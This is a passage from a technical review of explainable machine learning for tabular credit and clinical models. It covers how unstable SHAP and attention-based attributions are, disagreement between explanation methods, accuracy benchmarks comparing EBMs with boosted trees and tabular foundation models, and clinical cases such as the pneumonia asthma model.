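Hwang and colleagues confirm that replacing the background sample with K-Means cluster centres also greatly reduces the variation between runs. But on the Give Me Some Credit data, attributions from cluster centres were roughly three to eight times further from the full-background result than those from random rows. Their top three features differed from the full-background top three in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

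For instance, in the loan example, suppose K-Means puts applicants with low card use in one cluster and those with high card use in another. In each cluster, 10% have a late payment, so the average is 0.1. The software rounds each average to the nearest value in the data, which is 0, so the background has no late payments. Our applicant's late payment now gets 1.75 instead of 1.575, and card use gets 1 instead of 1.025. Every rerun gives the same numbers, but they measure the applicant against people who never pay late.

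Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) with explanations of uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit data, explanations of the confident ones varied more for several models. This is probably because a predicted risk of 7% counts as confident there, although it is almost the same as the average. The attributions for such a prediction add up to nearly zero and may all be tiny, so small errors can reorder them.

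Unstable reasons matter less for these borrowers, since a lender would normally approve them. But reasons can also be unstable for rejections. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant in the German Credit data whom the FT-Transformer rated a bad risk with 94% probability. In one run, the top reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

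### Retraining and the Rashomon set

Removing all the sampling noise would still leave the differences between the many good models in the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses describe the same murder differently. Formally, the set contains the models of a given type that satisfy

loss of the model ≤ lowest achievable loss + ε

where ε is a margin that the analyst chooses. As *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) explains, Breiman's worry was that nobody would know which model to interpret. He suggested combining many good models into one, but there may also be many equally good combinations.

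Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate the effect with FICO's credit data. They shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose:

| Model | AUC | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 15% | 1% | 12% |
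| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The AUCs differ by less than their variation between test samples, but the models rely on different features. An explanation of one model could show an applicant that high card balances were the main problem, while an explanation of another could show that they hardly mattered, and both could be faithful to the models they explain.

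These four models are of different types, so retraining one of them would usually change less. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings across 100 models of credit card default. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, but a feature for one month's repayment status had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. An analyst could therefore safely report the top feature, but the repayment feature's rank would have depended on which model they trained.

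The choice of measure can change which type of model seems more stable. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air or by surface transport. They repeated the training 20 times and compared all 190 pairs of SHAP rankings for each model. Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But the boosted trees and the random forest had the most stable top five, usually sharing four or five features between runs, compared with only two or three for one neural network. The many unimportant features had lowered the trees' correlations. Each run used a new split of the data, so these figures combine the effects of new training rows and new random seeds.

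Interpretable models also have this problem, and the variation appears in the formula itself. For example, logistic regression and the additive model in the FICO comparison differ on the effect of card balances. An EBM's error bars show some of this variation, but the samples behind them share many rows, so the bars may understate how much a curve would change with new data.

Separate curves can also have wide error bars even when their sum is stable. For example, if a credit file contains two nearly identical late-payment columns, one sample might give them effects of 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.3 and 0.7. Both columns have wide error bars, although their combined effect is 1 each time. An analyst should therefore also calculate an error bar for the sum of closely related terms.

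Rudin and colleagues reply that experts can now choose directly from the set of good models. Newer algorithms can find all or many of the good sparse trees, sparse additive models and scorecards, often within minutes. One search produced 1,365 sparse trees for the COMPAS data, and users can browse them in an interactive display. A lender could search such a set for a model in which more missed payments never lower the predicted risk, instead of accepting the first model the software returned.

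An analyst can also report a feature's importance across the whole set of good models, but that set may be unstable. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a 124-row dataset 500 times, and the number of good models per sample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not rely on it. In another, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which made it look essential.

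The method accounts for variation across both resampled datasets and good models. For each resampled dataset, it finds the good models and calculates the share in which a feature's importance is at most k. It then averages these shares over all the samples. If the feature's importance is at most k in 4 of 10 good models for one sample and 700 of 1,000 for another, the result is (40% + 70%)/2 = 55%. Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has. Repeating this for different values of k gives a full distribution of the feature's importance.

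This is a good way to study which features matter in the data. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, who needs an explanation of the specific model that made the decision. It also works only for types of model where a computer can list the good models, which excludes most large neural networks and boosted models.

### TabNet's masks across seeds

In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) provide some of the best evidence on retrained attention models. They created data with ten features, three of them informative. One feature determined the outcome for 45% of rows, another for 35% and a third for the remaining 20%. They trained TabNet with ten random seeds, and every model was at least 99.6% accurate. TabNet's attention masks ranked the three features in the expected order in only four runs. In three others, an irrelevant feature ranked third.

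Differences between the models cannot fully explain those three runs. A model that ignored the third informative feature would have to guess for a fifth of the rows, so its accuracy could reach only about 90%. All three models were more than 99.8% accurate, so they must have used that feature, and the irrelevant feature can have had little effect on their predictions. This suggests that the mask rankings were unfaithful as well as unstable. Averaging the parameters of ten mask networks in a different model, XTab, consistently gave the expected order.

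Wa, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*, propose a score for this kind of variation, called InterpreStability. They train several models, correlate the feature importances of each pair, and convert each correlation into points:

| Correlation | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
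| Below 0 | 0 |

The score is the average correlation if every correlation is above 0.9, and the average number of points otherwise. With nine TabNets trained on credit card default data, the score was 0.45 for 2,333 rows, 0.47 for 5,000 and 0.59 for 10,000. More data helped, but even the highest score is only "moderate" on the researchers' scale.

The score is crude, since correlations of 0.51 and 0.69 get the same value but 0.89 and 0.91 get different ones. Low scores are also easy to overrate, because nearly unrelated importances still score 0.2. Wa and colleagues' modified TabNet scored 0.98 on the full credit dataset of 30,000 rows, but only 0.23 on a breast cancer dataset of 569 rows. Many hospital datasets are closer in size to the breast cancer dataset.

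Such instability is hard to detect from accuracy. Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *InterpreTabNet*, trained the original TabNet with 20 seeds on the Adult census data, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.56 percentage points. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that explanations of text classifiers also changed between seeds, with attention and gradient explanations showing much the same pattern.

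### When methods disagree

Two methods can also give different explanations of the same model's prediction for the same person. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Almost all thought attribution sizes could not be compared across methods.

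Krishna and colleagues defined measures of agreement between explanations. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires those features to be in the same position. If one explanation ranks late payment first and card use second, and another reverses them, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement counts a common feature only if both explanations give it the same direction.

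"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six explanation methods on the COMPAS and German Credit data. The methods generally agreed less on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods share, is easy to overestimate on COMPAS because the paper compares the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random lists would score 0.71 on average. Rank correlation, which uses all the features, was sometimes negative.

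Some methods disagree because they measure different things. In the loan model without its interaction, the gradients are 1 for a late payment and 1.5 for card use, so a gradient explanation ranks card use first. The SHAP values are 0.9 and 0.75, which put the late payment first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient shows how sensitive the score is to each feature, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average. Krishna and colleagues found that even among gradient methods, some agreed closely with each other and strongly disagreed with the rest.

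In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations and, when the two disagreed, chose which to rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs 7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, which can test only whether an explanation is plausible.

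Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules or no solution. Of the 14 people who responded, seven had personal rules, five had no method and two used a measure such as fidelity. These responses show that the problem is real, but the sample is too small to estimate how common each response is in the profession.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That might produce models that are easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It is often better to decide what question the explanation should answer and then choose a method that answers it. A lender that wants to know why an applicant scored above the average needs a different method from one that wants to know which small change would lower the score most.

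### Reporting an explanation as a distribution

Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating an explanation and reporting how much it varies. For the German Credit applicant with a 94% predicted risk, five runs gave:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
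| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

A feature is part of the stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant has no stable core, so any list of three main reasons would be partly arbitrary. The case is extreme, since the typical applicant in that dataset has a stable core of three features.

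Five runs are too few to identify a reliable core of top-ranked features. A feature with a 50% chance of ranking in the top three on each run has a 19% chance of doing so in at least four of five runs. Its chance of doing so in at least 16 of 20 runs is 0.6%.

A lender should reduce sampling noise before reporting what remains. When KernelSHAP uses every coalition, averaging five explanations with 100 background rows each gives exactly the same result as one explanation with all 500 rows. The lender can therefore reduce the noise simply by using a larger background or, for tree models, by using TreeSHAP with a large fixed background. If two attributions are still too close to separate, the lender can report them as tied. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) bases a stability measure on the gaps between attributions, and finds that SHAP's rankings were easier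 to separate than those of the other methods it tested on decision trees and logistic regression.

Averaging explanations over 20 retrained models would give an applicant reasons that no single model had used. The lender should explain the decision with the model that made it, and keep the range across retrained models for its own checks and for claims about borrowers in general. If the main reason for many rejections changes with every retraining, the lender may want to choose a different model from the Rashomon set.

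Neither kind of variation measures faithfulness. In the freight study, two models shared only about three of their top five features on average. Yet when Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's own top five with average values, the predicted probabilities changed by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for random features. The rankings differed, but each identified features that its own model used. A lender that judged methods only by how well their reruns agreed would prefer K-Means backgrounds to random rows. But for the decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed from the full-background result 89% of the time with K-Means backgrounds, compared with 6% with random rows.

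## Accuracy, and models trained to output their own attributions

Even with many good models to choose from, a lender needs to know whether the best glass-box model predicts as well as the best black box. Rudin argued that it usually does on well-prepared structured data, but she wrote before tabular foundation models existed.

### The accuracy gap

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared an EBM with boosted trees, neural networks, foundation models and linear models on 51 datasets. It rated them with Elo scores, on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. After tuning and averaging several versions of each model, the EBM scored 1292, the boosted-tree program LightGBM 1532 and linear models 919. These scores imply that the EBM loses to LightGBM on about four datasets in five and beats a linear model on about nine in ten.

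LightGBM had the higher AUC on 20 of the 30 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the EBM had the higher AUC on six, and they tied on four. But LightGBM's median lead was only 0.002, so it correctly ranked about two more of every 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case. Its lead exceeded 0.01 on only three datasets, none of them about health or credit. The gap was much larger on the 13 datasets with a numerical outcome, where the EBM's typical error was 10% higher at the median.

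Some individual results show the range. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for log loss and error:

| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted trees | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| German Credit | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
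| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.840 |
| Polish company bankruptcy | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Maternal health risk | Log loss | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.459 | 0.405 |
| Aerofoil noise | Error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Protein structure | Error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

On the four consumer credit datasets, a lender loses almost no accuracy by using an EBM. The largest gap, 0.009 on German Credit, is less than half the standard deviation between test splits. On the home equity data, every method except linear models and nearest neighbours scored between 0.793 and 0.801, which suggests that the columns contain little further predictive information. The linear models did clearly worse on most of these datasets, so the near-equality holds for additive models with curves but not for every simple formula.

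The aerofoil and protein results are very different. An EBM can combine features only in pairs, and these physical outcomes probably depend on several measurements at once.

The maternal health result looks more worrying for hospitals. A log loss of 0.557 means the EBM typically gave the correct risk group a probability of about 57%, compared with 67% for the best foundation model. But a tuned nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outcomes of similar patients, also beat the EBM, with a log loss of 0.490. That could mean many test patients had near-duplicates among the 1,014 rows, in which case the advantage over the EBM might disappear with new patients.

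Foundation models have widened the gap. On the 20 yes-or-no datasets small enough for TabPFN's second version, its median lead over the EBM was between 0.004 and 0.005, compared with between 0.001 and 0.002 for LightGBM. TabPFN led by at least 0.01 on seven of the 20. On the bankruptcy data, the EBM wrongly ranked 36 of every 1,000 pairs of a bankrupt and a solvent company, compared with 19 for TabPFN.

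Newer foundation models are even stronger. *TabPFN-3* reports that its best version leads all models outside the TabPFN family by over 200 Elo points on TabArena, which implies winning at least three in four comparisons. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that the newest foundation models had a win rate of about 83% against boosted trees and neural networks on 189 classification tasks. Both figures measure how often the models win, so the margins on credit data could still be tiny. The older finding of near-equality therefore still holds for consumer credit, but a lender to companies could lose meaningful accuracy by insisting on an EBM.

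The benchmark only partly tests Rudin's claim, which concerned data that analysts had carefully prepared. Erickson and colleagues used the columns as they found them and acknowledge that building better ones could change the ranking. They also excluded datasets that require a split by time, but a lender needs a model that works on next year's applicants. A lender should therefore compare candidate models on applications made after those used for training.

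The EBM results also come from averaging several EBMs. If the software averages their log-odds, the combined model is still a single additive model, with averaged curves. If it averages their probabilities, the combined model is no longer exactly additive, and the lender would have to explain several models at once.

An EBM is also not the best glass box for every dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 yes-or-no datasets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, generally did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead, and properties such as a dataset's size or class balance did not reliably predict which method would do best. A hospital that wants a readable risk score should therefore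 try several methods.

Billa and colleagues included no black-box models, so they could not measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. They cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. In their own study, Billa and colleagues found that methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

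*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose the interaction terms for an additive model. The lender would then deploy the additive model, whose terms remain readable even if the foundation model is opaque.

### Explaining a foundation model

A foundation model such as TabPFN contains no compact formula for default risk from which a lender could read the reasons for a prediction. Its pretrained weights are the same for every dataset, and it predicts loan default by processing the lender's training rows. An EBM, by contrast, stores a curve for each feature, and boosted trees store the trees that TreeSHAP analyses.

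Post-hoc methods still work on tabular foundation models, because many of them need only the model's predictions, but the computation they require changes. Molnar (2026), in *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, points out that ordinary models take a lot of computation to train and little to run, while foundation models take little to train and a lot to run. "Training" one mostly means loading its weights and preparing the table. In Molnar's test on a laptop, permutation importance for a table of 1,000 rows took 104 seconds, because the method needs 26 times as many predictions as scoring the test rows.

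KernelSHAP with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows needs 102,400 predictions to explain the model's output for one applicant. In Erickson and colleagues' tests, the foundation model TabICL took a median of 1.48 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a graphics processor. At that speed, one explanation would take about two and a half minutes.

Software can reduce this computation. Molnar recommends sending many rows to the model in one call, because each call has to process the training table again. *TabPFN-3* also reports that its SHAP calculations are up to 120 times faster than before. Slowness may soon stop being the main objection to using SHAP here.

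Methods that leave out a feature and retrain are relatively fast with a foundation model, because the analyst only has to delete the column and run the model again. Molnar found that this took TabICL about as long as shuffling the column, whereas retraining a random forest took ten times as long as shuffling.

As with other retraining tests, though, the result shows whether the remaining columns can replace a feature, not whether the original prediction relied on it. A lender should therefore not use it to give reasons for a denial.

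Researchers have also looked inside the model for intermediate steps that people can interpret. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* tested TabPFN's second version on data that followed the rule z = a·b + c, then trained simple linear models, called probes, to recover quantities from the model's internal representations. The probes recovered the product a·b from the middle layers. In similar tasks, they recovered the answer by layer 5, although the model's own output step could not read it correctly until about layer 8.

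This suggests that TabPFN calculates in stages, but a probe can recover information that the model never uses. To test whether TabPFN uses the product, the researchers would have to alter it inside the model and check whether the answer changes. They also tried to recover the coefficients of linear rules, which would be closer to what a lender needs. Probes failed when the researchers pooled runs on separate datasets, apparently because the model encoded the coefficients differently each time. Probes succeeded when one large table contained all the rules, but the researchers suspect that the probes were identifying which rule a row belonged to instead of recovering its coefficients. A lender therefore has no known place inside TabPFN to look up the weight of a late payment.

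### Training a model to output Shapley values

Another approach is to make the model produce attributions along with its prediction. Alkhatib and colleagues proposed this in 2025 with a model called ViaSHAP, which predicts by adding up estimated Shapley values. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, applied the idea to a small version of TabPFN and called the result ShapPFN. Its score is

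f(x) = base + Σ φⱼ(x)

where the base is the same for every new applicant and φⱼ(x) is the contribution of feature j. A transformer first mixes information between features and between rows. A small output network then turns each feature's final representation into a contribution, and another calculates the base from the training labels.

Nothing in this formula makes the contributions Shapley values, so Sena and Azevedo add a penalty to the usual loss for wrong predictions. During training, they choose random coalitions of features, fill in the other features from K random rows, and average the model's outputs. The penalty is

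average over coalitions S of w(S) × [ base + Σ φⱼ(x) for j in S − average output with only S known ]²

with the same weights w(S) as KernelSHAP. In effect, the model learns during pretraining to solve KernelSHAP's regression in advance, so it needs no extra queries when it explains a new case. The random rows also mean that the contributions approximate interventional SHAP.

Besides improving the contributions, the penalty can have the side effect of weakening the model's interactions, because either change reduces it. When only the late payment is known, our applicant's average score is 0.25, but the base and the exact Shapley value add up to −1.1 + 1.575 = 0.475. The difference of 0.225 is half of the interaction's effect in the purified formula, and a more accurate attribution cannot remove it. The same happens when only card use is known.

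Sena and Azevedo's tuning results are consistent with this concern. When they raised the weight of the penalty from 1 to 10 and then 50, the average AUC on their tuning datasets fell from 0.829 to 0.798 and 0.777. A heavy penalty could also hurt simply by leaving less emphasis on the outcomes. With the weight of 1 that they chose, the average AUC was no lower than that of nanoTabPFN, the small model on which they based ShapPFN:

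| Model | Average AUC on 45 datasets | R² against KernelSHAP on 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, second version | 0.872 | not tested |
| Random forest | 0.851 | not tested |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.848 | not tested |
| ShapPFN | 0.848 | 0.963 |
| ShapPFN without the penalty | 0.837 | 0.179 |

ShapPFN's contributions came close to an R² of 1, which would mean an exact match with KernelSHAP's values. It explained 50 rows in an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. A few slow datasets dominate KernelSHAP's average, but even its median of about two minutes is roughly 2,000 times ShapPFN's average.

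The test covered only datasets with about ten features or fewer, because KernelSHAP was too slow for the rest. Sena and Azevedo had also pretrained the model on tables with two to five features. A credit file may have dozens of overlapping columns, and nobody yet knows how well the model's contributions match SHAP on data like that.

ShapPFN is also limited by its accuracy. On average, it did slightly worse than a random forest, which TreeSHAP can explain quickly and exactly for a given background. The method would be more useful if researchers could add it to a foundation model as accurate as the full TabPFN without making its predictions less accurate.

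### Whether these attributions are intrinsic

ShapPFN's contributions are literally intrinsic, because the model adds them up to get its score. The version without the penalty also adds up its contributions, but they match SHAP poorly. On a blood-donation dataset, their R² against SHAP values was −0.83, worse than giving every feature the average attribution.

With an EBM, a reader can look up what would happen without the late payment. ShapPFN computes the late payment's contribution from the whole row and the training table. If the applicant reduced their card use, every feature's contribution could change, including the late payment's, and the lender would have to run the model again to find out how.

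Nobody can check the contributions by following the network's calculations, so Sena and Azevedo had to use KernelSHAP, a post-hoc method, as the standard. In practice, ShapPFN quickly approximates SHAP for its own predictions. An analyst can make KernelSHAP more accurate by using more coalitions, but a trained ShapPFN has no equivalent setting. Its errors are hard to notice in an individual case because the contributions always add up correctly. A lender using such a model should regularly compare a sample of its explanations with KernelSHAP, especially for rejected applicants.

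NAMformer keeps more of an additive model's readability. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, combine separate curves with a transformer:

score = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G(x)

Each fⱼ uses its feature's representation before the transformer mixes it with the others, so a person can plot the full curve. G is the transformer's output for the whole row and can contain interactions among any number of features. The curves are intrinsic explanations, like an EBM's, but G is a black box.

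Without a restriction, G could learn everything and leave the curves flat. Thielmann and colleagues prevent this by randomly removing terms during training, so the model cannot always rely on G. They argue mathematically that each curve then approximates the average outcome among people with a given value of its feature. The argument depends on training steps in which only one curve remains. With eight features and the 10% removal rate from their simulations, a particular curve would be alone about once in 100 million steps if the removals were independent, so the proof offers little practical reassurance.

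The simulations are better evidence. They generated outcomes from known curves plus the product of all the features. With nine features, NAMformer's curves had an average R² of 0.76 to 0.83 against the true ones, depending on how it encoded the inputs, compared with 0.33 for an EBM. However, the test favours NAMformer because an EBM has no term that can represent a product of nine features.

The intended curves can also mislead when columns overlap. In the loan model, the average score is 0.25 for people with a late payment and −1.25 for people without one, so the curve for L should rise by 1.5. If the data also include the identical column C, its curve should rise by 1.5 too. The two curves would count the same late payment twice, and G would have to subtract the excess without readers seeing it. A lender using NAMformer should report the size of G for each applicant and treat the curves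 as an incomplete explanation when G is large.

Whether G is worth including depends on the task. On Californian house prices, NAMformer's mean squared error was 0.173, compared with 0.194 for an EBM with pairwise terms and 0.159 for XGBoost. On each of the four binary classification datasets, the three models' AUCs were within 0.003 of one another, so a lender or hospital with similar data could use the EBM, which has no hidden term to explain.

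## Explanations in clinical decisions

Hospitals can use explanations to find faults in a model before deploying it, and clinicians can use them to judge whether to follow a particular prediction. The best-known fault of this kind occurred in models of pneumonia risk.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.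 If a hospital had sent them home because their predicted risk was low, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. There might have been a similar pattern for pregnant women, for instance, who might also have received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, they could change the weight by hand.

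Two decades later, in 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with an early relative of the EBM. The data covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died, and 46 features. The results on 4,352 test patients were:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
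| Additive model with 10 pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The additive models did best, although the differences are small and come from a single test set. The table leaves out the neural networks from the 1990s, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That would put them roughly level with the best additive model.

The new model again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but now as a separate, visible term. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's total score is −2 in log-odds, a 12% predicted risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.4 to that score. Deleting the term raises the predicted risk to 17%, and changing it to +0.4 raises it to 23%. Clinicians would have to choose the new value themselves, because the data include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

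The plots also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk as well, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded value in that range, apparently because staff had entered normal heart rates as 0.

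### Whether SHAP would have found the fault

SHAP did not exist in its current form in 2015, but an analyst could now apply it to boosted trees trained on the same data. If the trees had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, interventional SHAP would normally give asthma a negative attribution for those patients, and anyone who plotted these values would see the problem.

The analyst might never make that plot, though, because summary plots usually rank features by their average absolute SHAP value and show only the top ones. If 5% of patients have asthma and it lowers the log-odds by 0.4, its average absolute SHAP value is only about 0.04, because most patients don't have it. A feature with half the effect that is present in half the patients would average 0.1. A rare condition can therefore rank near the bottom even when misjudging it is dangerous. Sorting an additive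 model's terms by average size has the same weakness, so in either case someone should look at every feature.

An editable term helps most when the analyst has to repair the fault. Boosted trees have no single asthma term to delete. If the analyst removes the asthma column and retrains, the model may recover part of the pattern through wheezing or chronic lung disease. The same can happen if the analyst keeps the column but constrains the model so that asthma never lowers the prediction. Subtracting asthma's SHAP value from each score would also be a poor repair, because that value includes shares of interactions with other features and depends on the background data.

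In an additive model, the hospital can change one term without changing the others, but it still has to check related terms. Deleting the asthma term would not remove the similar effect of chronic lung disease, and a pairwise term could also contain part of the asthma effect.

This advantage shrinks as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and about 196,000 training patients. The additive model matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers sorted the terms for three patients and discussed only the top six for each. One patient had a 93% predicted risk, and the top six terms were all drugs, most of them linked to cancer treatment. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than four. SHAP would give a clinician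 a similar-looking list, although the numbers here are the model's own terms.

### From the model to the disease

SHAP plots are now routine in papers on clinical prediction, even when the model has a built-in explanation. The liver-cancer study described earlier used both SHAP and TabNet's masks. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) also used both in *Deep Learning-Based 30-Day Mortality Prediction*. They trained their models on data from 865 intensive-care patients whose cancer had spread to the bones or bone marrow, 266 of whom died within 30 days. TabNet reached an AUC of 0.88 on held-out patients and 0.83 to 0.84 on two outside groups.

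Wang and colleagues describe TabNet as interpretable and discuss its masks step by step. Albumin, a blood protein, was prominent in the first step, calcium in the second, and the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, in the last. SHAP ranked the same three features highest and also showed the direction of each effect.

The paper then uses these results to discuss treatment, but some of the risks it describes run in the opposite direction to those in the SHAP plots. Low calcium went with a higher predicted risk of death in the plots, but the discussion warns about high calcium and recommends lowering it. A separate survival analysis did find worse outcomes with high calcium, so both extremes may be dangerous, but Wang and colleagues do not resolve the conflict. Similarly, SHAP linked low haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) to death, while the discussion explains why high values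 are harmful. The paper also recommends correcting patients' potassium levels. Potassium ranks fifth by SHAP but is missing from the paper's list of the model's 11 features.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether treating high calcium improves survival in these patients. Still, a clinician who followed the recommendation because "the model" supported it would move patients towards values that the model assigned a higher risk.

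In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model on Routine Laboratory Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tabular foundation model to try to detect a form of asthma whose main symptom is a cough. They developed the model using 54 blood measurements from 533 patients. SHAP ranked sodium first and a measure of clotting time second. In their discussion, they link sodium to research on salty diets and airway inflammation, link clotting to asthma, and conclude that the study offers "new pathophysiological insights".

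Simpler explanations are possible. Yang and colleagues had no records of the patients' outpatient medication, and they acknowledge that diuretics or anticoagulants could have affected the results. Diuretics can change sodium levels, and some anticoagulants lengthen clotting time. Doctors also order some clotting tests only when they suspect a particular problem. TabPFN received the missing values as missing, so its predictions could depend on which tests doctors had ordered. SHAP values cannot be used to distinguish these explanations from a biological cause. XGBoost also had a higher AUC than TabPFN at the outside hospital (0.912 against 0.858), and it may have relied on different measurements.

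The SHAP values here support only the claim that TabPFN's predictions generally rose with sodium. Researchers would need to compare patients directly to show that those with this asthma have higher sodium, and they would need evidence about what happens when sodium changes to show that it contributes to the disease.

Wording can hide these differences. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) has "determinants" in its title, but its text describes the SHAP patterns as "hypothesis-generating". In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) go further by calling numbers inside an FT-Transformer "biomarkers" and comparing them to creatinine, a blood measurement that doctors use to judge kidney function. Doctors can interpret creatinine because researchers have compared it with kidney function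 in many patients. Numbers inside a network have not been studied this way, and retraining the network could change their meaning. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues also translated rules about the internal numbers into rules about ordinary measurements. For heart disease, the translated rules missed much of what the originals had captured, and the average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.985 to 0.717.

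In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to show that triglycerides, a type of blood fat, contributed to their model's predictions, though less than age and an existing cognitive test. They treated this as a reason for further study. Triglyceride levels changed differently over time in patients who developed cognitive impairment, but in a separate group of 30 patients, total triglycerides did not differ significantly between those with and without impairment. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a mechanism.

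Many papers also treat agreement with medical knowledge as evidence that a model is sound. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features and machine learning* (2026), about a thickening of the heart muscle, calls this agreement "reassuring". Such agreement rules out some gross errors, but the pneumonia model's asthma term was dangerous even though most of the model's curves, including those for age, cancer and fever, agreed with medical knowledge.

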